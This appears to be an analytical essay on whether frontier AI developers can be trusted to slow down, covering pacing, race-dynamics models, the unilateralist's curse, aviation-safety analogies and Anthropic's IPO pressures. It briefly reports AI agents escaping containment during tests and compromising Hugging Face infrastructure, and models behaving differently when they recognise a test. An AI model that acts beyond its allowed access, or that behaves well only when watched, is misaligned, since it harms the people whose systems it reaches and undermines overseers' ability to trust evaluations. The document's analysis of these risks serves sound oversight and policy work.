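# Whether AI developers can be trusted to build powerful systems slowly and under tight control

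## What proceeding slowly and under tight control would involve

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026 the main ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. China has its own developers, including DeepSeek. The leading companies say they build carefully, test as they go and would hold a model back if safety fell behind, but these statements aren't enough to show whether a given company will do so.

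In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said the whole field should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Business Standard reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed it. Their companies kept competing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Anthropic also told investors in its IPO prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

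Amodei calls the proposal pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause would go further and halt training or research above some level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and asked for legislation instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised the essay as a warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei, who himself heads a frontier developer, put it more mildly, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

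### How a model is built, and where a developer could hold back

A developer builds a model in steps and can slow down at any of them, but it gives up much more by slowing down at some steps than at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists these steps in order, though in practice they overlap.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) until they capture patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can hold back at this stage by starting the run later or making it smaller. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least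 six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The main cost of such a delay is computing power that the company has already agreed to pay for. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will come to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so six weeks of it would cost a little over $4 billion. Anthropic would waste at most that much on this contract, and probably far less, since it can use the same chips to serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime. By comparison, the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Published totals for its computing commitments range from $475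 billion to about $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel most of the $475 billion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Post-training follows, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers use this stage to make a model more capable and to improve its alignment, meaning how far it pursues what its developers and users intend. Holding back means cutting a run short when the model's behaviour looks wrong, then retraining. This takes staff time and computing power and gives up some of the expected gain. OpenAI held back in roughly this way in August 2026. Business Standard reported that the company temporarily slowed its scaling and delayed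 parts of the development of a model called Astra, partly because early evidence suggested Astra could reach the company's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI models since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the models run. A developer that postpones pretraining a new model can therefore keep improving the ones it already has.

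Developers test a model during post-training and before anyone uses it. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping with biological weapons, and for bad behaviour, such as deception. Proceeding slowly means waiting for the results and acting on them. This takes time, as well as people and chips that could have gone into a stronger model. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research and development computing power to safety in a sample week in July 2026.

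Good test results are weaker evidence than they look, because performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in use. Models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they may be in a test, and this can make their behaviour there a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. In its prospectus, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

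Tests can also do harm themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that act on computers with little supervision, had got onto the internet during cybersecurity tests and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had run the agents with fewer safeguards than usual in order to measure the most they could do. (A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model: monitoring, access limits, filters against misuse, protection of its files against theft.)

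Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before or without public release. Much of it is research, because a strong model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei's September essay describes this process as already starting across the industry, while OpenAI has said that a fully autonomous form isn't happening yet.

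A developer can hold back at this stage by waiting for a fixed period after training before it uses a new model to build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, exempting alignment and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed the internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Such a delay doesn't affect customers at first, but it slows the developer's research. Anthropic seems to value that speed highly. Zvi reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and predicting that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Outsiders also know less about this stage than about any other.

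In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to selected customers or testers, or blocks its most dangerous capabilities for everyone else. Musk has suggested giving competitors early access so that they can look for security risks. The developer gives up most of its potential sales but can see how the model behaves with a manageable number of users.

General release makes the model available to anyone, through an app or through an interface that other companies use to build products. Some developers also publish the weights, which they cannot then recall. A developer that delays release loses revenue and competitive position. Amodei wrote in October 2026, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors that it might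 discover some capabilities only after release, and might have to withdraw or retrain a model at considerable expense.

### What an outsider could check

To find out whether a developer is going slowly, an outsider would have to measure how much more capable each model is than the last and how long that improvement took. A two-month delay to a pretraining run is only indirect evidence, because the developer can still improve its models in other ways.

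How the company uses the time also matters. Amodei argued in September that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Outsiders can look for signs that a company is doing so. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

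Tight control begins with staged development, which means building or releasing a system in steps and using tests between them to determine whether the developer takes the next one. For the tests to serve this purpose, the company has to say beforehand which results would stop it. Companies usually do this in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Zvi, who favours mandatory testing, points out that the major developers already test their models, but he doubts that the tests have real consequences.

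Control also requires containment and monitoring. A contained model can reach only the computers, files and networks that its developers have opened to it. Monitoring means that a person or another program watches what the model does and has time to react. Security specialists can test both by trying to get around them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, a number that could be seen as reassuring or alarming. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case so far of containment failing.

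The last requirement is someone who has the authority to halt a training run or withdraw a model, learns of problems in time, and is willing to act while expenses continue. Anthropic has said that it will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides what "satisfied" means. The objection is fair, and it applies to every purely voluntary delay.

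### Willing, able and open to inspection

An older and simpler reason for trusting developers is that an AI catastrophe would hurt them too, so anyone able to build a dangerous system will be careful with it. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter written for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, was among the first to point out that although few people would press a button they knew would cause a catastrophe, people may press it because they are confident it does something else. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined how careful people might come to that belief. The researchers in his story test their system in isolation and find that its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. An industry with too much invested to turn back takes these results as permission to go on, but the system behaves well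 only while it is weak. Both arguments show that self-interest protects only against dangers the developer can see, though neither shows that today's models are like the system in Bostrom's story.

Trust in a developer therefore depends on three things: whether it wants to be careful, whether it can be, and whether anyone else can tell. A company can meet one condition and not another. OpenAI ran its July tests to learn how dangerous its models were, which suggests it wanted to be careful, but it failed to contain them. Another company might have good tests and good security but decide it has no time to use them. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, was criticizing priorities more than skill when he complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

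A developer may also sincerely intend to keep a promise to stop but be unable to recognise when it should, which would make the promise of little use. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi replies that Amodei never explains why the company would find this out in time.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard the third part is. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day the run begins. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, which is some evidence of a delay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. On that basis, even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

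Amodei's remedy is to use embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to. Zvi reports that the access so far falls short of what was promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Anyone judging a particular developer can put these questions, and the answers together decide how far to trust it:

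1. How strong are the commercial and national pressures on it to hurry?
2. What are its grounds for thinking its own models safe, and what would change its mind?
3. What can its tests show at each stage, and what can they miss?
4. Does its safety framework commit it to anything, and who can rewrite the terms?
5. When keeping a promise became expensive, did it keep it?
6. How does it control the models that only its own staff use?
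7. Who can stop a project, and what happens to an employee who reports a problem?
8. How far does a delay of a given length really postpone dangerous capabilities?
9. What does the law require of it, and who enforces that?
10. Would its rivals slow down too, and could each of them check that the others had?

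## Judging the pressure: how competition reduces caution

Competition can make a company less careful than anyone in it would like. Testing and security take time and computing power, so a rival that does less of them can get ahead. The careful company then has a reason to do less too. If every company reasons this way, standards fall step by step in a race to the bottom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model that can be used to work out how far standards would fall and what would stop the decline.

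### A race between two developers

In the model, each developer has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins by building the first powerful AI. Only the winner's precautions then matter, because its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

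A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward the rival. When e is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking pays when

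s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore loses the race if it sets its safety above D/e. Since safety can't exceed 1, the highest level it can choose without losing is min(1, D/e), the same result as in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 in this second case, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.4. Winning would be worth 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. Either developer would choose complete safety if it had no rival.

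Armstrong and colleagues then average over all possible leads, drawing each developer's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more compared with skipping precautions, and it lowers the risk. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each developer knows | 2 developers, e = 1 | 5 developers, e = 1 | 2 developers, e = 0.5 | 5 developers, e = 0.5 |
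|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More competitors mean more risk in every row. The one exception in the paper arises when skill matters a great deal and developers know only their own capability. In that case, the weak developers are the ones that take the risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

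The paper's more surprising result is that the race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowledge adds to the danger because a developer that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, can gain by cutting precautions.

### Where real companies differ from the model

The model has one race with one winner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI, points out that AI development may have no finish line and that companies may just keep trying to stay ahead of each other. A company that loses one round can come back, and late entrants can learn from the leader's research and its mistakes with customers. This makes losing less damaging, but companies still hurry when the gaps between them are small. A company that expects recursive self-improvement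 may also behave as if there were a finish line, because it fears that whoever achieves it first will gain a permanent lead.

The model also counts every precaution as a loss of speed, although safety can help sales. Askell and colleagues describe the usual reasons: customers pay more for a product they know to be safe, and an unsafe one brings lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. These incentives are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

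The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a September draft of its prospectus that the market would reward reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

Customers seem to dislike safeguards that get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promoted its new models partly by saying they would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity. At the time, OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might block legitimate work by mistake. The percentages don't show whether Anthropic's filters became more accurate or looser.

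The model also includes only one kind of accident, a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Most real accidents harm the company responsible more than its rivals, which gives it a reason for care that the model leaves out, though that reason may not be enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but it built up a risk for the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. A game with individual players is only rough evidence about companies, which have far more to lose and more people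 who might object.

### When rivals would hold back

In the 2013 model, developers choose their safety level once. Real companies watch each other and adjust. In two papers from 2026, a pair of economists studied races in which developers do this.

The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two companies that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every advance at the frontier also carries some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each company sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from continuing alone, because a company that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. If the companies are slow to learn that their rival has stopped, both may keep racing forever, which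 makes disaster certain.

So information makes this race safer but the 2013 race more dangerous, because developers learn different things in each. In the 2013 model, they learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice. Here, they learn whether a rival has stopped while they can still respond. More openness doesn't always help even here, because when the companies only half trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

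The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), comes closer to what Amodei calls pacing. In its model, the companies can speed up or slow down at any time, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is danger only while the more capable company is ahead of that research. Both companies race when the danger is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between.

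Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and by 5% if they slowed to the pace of safety research, which moves at half their top speed. The companies then gain from slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year. Because they count only their own lost profits, everyone else who would suffer in a disaster has reason to want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

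Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced models for a while, because a company that stops pacing can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It argues that racing increases the danger to the side that races and makes the other side more likely to race, and that supporters may overestimate the benefits. *Racing to Ruin* supports part of this argument, concluding that when the danger is high enough, a company prefers to stop as long as its rival does. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every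 competitor joined it, though Amodei has since called a pause undesirable.

Whether companies can reach that outcome depends on five conditions, according to Askell and colleagues. Cooperation is more likely if:

- the companies trust each other
- they all gain a lot when everyone is careful
- a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much
- a company that cheats while others are careful doesn't gain much
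- they all lose heavily when nobody is careful

The last condition fits the AI industry best. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic's business by causing a public backlash and new regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The third and fourth conditions fit worst, because even a short lead is worth a lot of money.

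### What a lead is worth to Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives some idea of how strong the pressure is, though its sales figures are better evidence than its warnings. The warnings fill 93 of its 335 pages, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company also has a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, so a warning doesn't prove that it expects the event.

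More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If a new model were delayed by six months, many customers would keep using the older one, so Anthropic would lose less than 80% of its sales. But customers could also leave quickly, because 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much they used the models and little came from regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

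AI companies face plenty of competition for those customers. Hürriyet Daily News reported that models anyone can download are only about four months behind closed ones on average, and that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. At Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models, downloadable models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so it was losing volume much faster than income.

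The former analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. As growth slowed, the valuation investors expected dropped from the $2 trillion that shareholders were discussing in mid-August to about $1.3 trillion by the autumn. Falling prices and a summer lull may explain part of the slowdown. Zvi also blames a period when Anthropic's models were weak compared with OpenAI's. A cautious company risks this kind of setback whenever it holds a model back.

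Anthropic told investors, in a filing quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept fewer limits. The company also said that safety competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff, and that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

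Less than two months after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic said in an amended version of its prospectus that each Claude model helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development" (quoted by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Zvi concludes from the October filing that Anthropic won't do most of this slowing on its own, although it has delayed one training run.

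Anthropic has also made financial commitments that it can meet only by growing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the amended prospectus lists about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. This is more than the earlier published totals and equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the agreements run until 2045.

Even so, the company could survive a delay of several months. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million. But a delay would endanger the growth that its investors expect and its contracts are based on.

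Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and it gives many more people a stake in the company's growth. These shareholders have limited power to make it hurry, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which pledges to balance profit against the public good. In Boston 25 News's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that refuse fewer requests.

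Developers don't all face the same pressure. Google and Meta have advertising income to fall back on, while nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools. A late model should therefore hurt Google's finances less than Anthropic's, though Google won't necessarily be more patient.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives it as the reason for founding the company. A careful developer can publish its safety methods for others to use, attract people who care about safety, and give the public enough information to demand the same care from its rivals. Amodei accepts that there is a race to the bottom too, but thinks a responsible company can do a lot to counteract it.

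His best evidence comes from hiring. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because researchers can judge a developer's safety work far better than ordinary customers can. In the terms of the 2013 model, a precaution that attracts good researchers slows a company down but also adds to its capability, so the company could be careful without falling behind.

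A company can also make its income depend on safety. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* described a 2025 example. Anthropic had promised not to release certain models without adequate safeguards, so it risked losing customers if it didn't finish the safeguards on time. The company argued that its policy had led rivals to compete on safety too. Critics doubted that such promises would last as competition increased.

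Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect exists, but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could give other companies a false idea of what matters. His main objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He believes the standard at the top is still too low, so the world gets faster development without enough safety. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

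The two men disagree about which effect is larger, and the model gives a rough sense of how they trade off. When hostility between developers (e) is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, a third developer raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. To offset this, its good example would have to reduce hostility among all three to about 0.75, or make precautions less burdensome, which the model doesn't cover. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and it is hard to say how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without him.

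Amodei also writes that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others upward, though less strongly. A developer that wanted the lead only for safety could therefore stay slightly behind and keep some of its influence. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the most advanced models, and sales explain that aim better than the race to the top does. But the company gave up part of its lead when it held back Mythos, so it doesn't put staying ahead above everything else.

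## Judging a developer's confidence in its own safety

In the race models, developers neglect safety because they want to win. A developer that cares only about the common good can still do harm if it misjudges the risk, and when several companies can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

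### Why the most optimistic developer decides

The idea comes from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one who guesses highest wins, so the winner often pays too much. Now suppose that six developers are each considering a step that is in fact too dangerous, such as letting a new model run research without supervision. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is

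1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%.

With twelve developers it would be 72%. Nobody in this example is reckless, and nobody's estimate is biased.

Sharing information helps a great deal if the developers make different mistakes. If the six averaged their estimates and all acted on the result, most of the errors would cancel out. A majority vote would do nearly as well, because it would fail only if at least four of the six were wrong, which happens about once in 800 cases. But developers that share methods, tests and former employees probably share some mistakes too. The table extends the calculation to shared mistakes, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution.

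| Outcome for a dangerous step | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate and at least one goes ahead | 47% | 32% | 10% |
| All follow the average estimate and go ahead | under 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| All six wrongly judge the step safe | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 10% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement between developers less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found the same effect in simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about 1.5% of questions. The correlated panels also split less often, so there was less disagreement to signal a possible error.

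*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains how a developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to its rivals. Its choice matters only if the other five developers have held back, and in that case it should suspect its own judgment. If all six are right 90% of the time and the step was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a step that only one of them considers safe has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being safe. The post cites research showing that companies bidding in US federal auctions correct well for a similar problem. AI developers get less practice at this, and they may not know which steps their rivals have rejected.

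Later checks can also make one optimist's mistake harmless. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thought the unilateralist's curse mattered most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters, and named future AI as an example of all three.

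### Who builds AI, and how long they think safety will take

People who think a technology is too dangerous to build usually don't build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who decided against it early and never acquired the means. Suppose only the more optimistic half of experts start or join AI companies. Everyone who would wrongly approve the dangerous step is in that half, so each developer's chance of error doubles from 10% to 20%, and the chance that at least one of six goes ahead rises from 47% to 74%.

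Amodei writes that he chose to work on AI partly because he thought its risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Someone who thought no choice could make AI safe would be unlikely to run an AI company.

Some people who work at AI companies think the risk is large. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People at such a company probably share a belief that the world is better off if they take part. Outsiders should examine that belief with particular care, because people who reject it tend to leave or never join. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

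People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. This planning fallacy is especially dangerous in AI because safety work can finish late while capabilities arrive early. If a company expects good safeguards in 12 months and dangerous capabilities in 18, a 50% overrun on the safeguards would use up its expected six-month margin. Hubinger has said that recursive self-improvement is "happening faster than we thought", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

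### How a run of successes can hide a danger

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch and its crew of seven died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets, and NASA had known for years that such seals were eroding. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes in *System Effects* how engineers and managers who wanted safe flights came to accept this damage, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

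Engineers came to accept the damage gradually. They investigated it, tried a repair and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Often the next shuttle came back with less damage or none, which seemed to show that the repair had worked. When the damage returned, they compared it with what they had already accepted. They dismissed the worst cases as freak events and came to see frequent erosion as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

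Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to convince managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. By then, only the people who wanted to wait had to prove their case.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a 3% chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights almost half the time (0.97^24 ≈ 48%).

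Before the Challenger accident, NASA stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its schedule left no time to study problems thoroughly if the shuttle seemed to tolerate them. An AI company that has halted one plainly dangerous project could likewise be careless about ambiguous warnings. NASA also held a four-level safety review before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers' own analysis. Everyone knew about the erosion of the booster seals, but few people outside the project could tell how serious it was. Vaughan found the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, after NASA had grown used to damage from falling foam.

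Boeing both misjudged and concealed a danger in its 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct this in time, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed them four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but kept its assumption, and the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA.

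The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX killed 189 people in October 2018. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be more than 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or about one every two years. It assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Scaled to the fewer than 400 aircraft then in service, the FAA's figures imply only a 1% or 2% chance of a crash within three months, so its assumption about pilots was probably much too optimistic.

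Boeing and the FAA concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. NASA's staff had also believed that they had done everything possible for safety by following every rule.

These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Aircraft engineers know what normal performance looks like and can usually trace a crash to its cause. AI developers have no comparable standard, so they could drift further from safe practice before noticing. Unlike a rubber seal, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, but the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

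Other differences favour AI developers. A model in public use produces many more small failures to learn from than 24 shuttle flights did. Developers also disclose some of their bad results. Zvi, usually a harsh critic, says risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain embarrassing or very alarming findings.

### What leaders say about the risk

Many of the people who run AI companies openly call their work dangerous. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew. A year later, Altman said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)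 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

Researchers outside these companies disagree even more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These numbers show that several leaders take the danger seriously, and Coxon says that executives express fear in private but choose milder words in public. The numbers aren't measurements, though. Hinton calls them gut feelings, and they don't all refer to the same event. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while "really, really badly" could cover a lot more.

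So these leaders' confidence is mostly in their own ability to reduce the risk. Amodei told CNN in September 2026 that a single probability makes AI sound like a roll of the dice. He prefers to say that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and could exceed 10% if it takes the wrong one, NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports.

This can be true and still leave a large risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% on the right path and 50% on the wrong one. Amodei's earlier figure of 25% would then imply a 48% chance of taking the wrong path. A careful company can't choose the path alone, because its rivals and governments also affect the outcome.

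### How small the risk can be made

In November Amodei wrote that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), even if AI speeds up their work. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate the agreement during the pause.

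The two sides disagree mainly about how much safety research remains. Hubinger's view of the current situation supports Lifland. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve ...". He also considers the risk from present models low. Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei gives no argument for his optimism about future ones.

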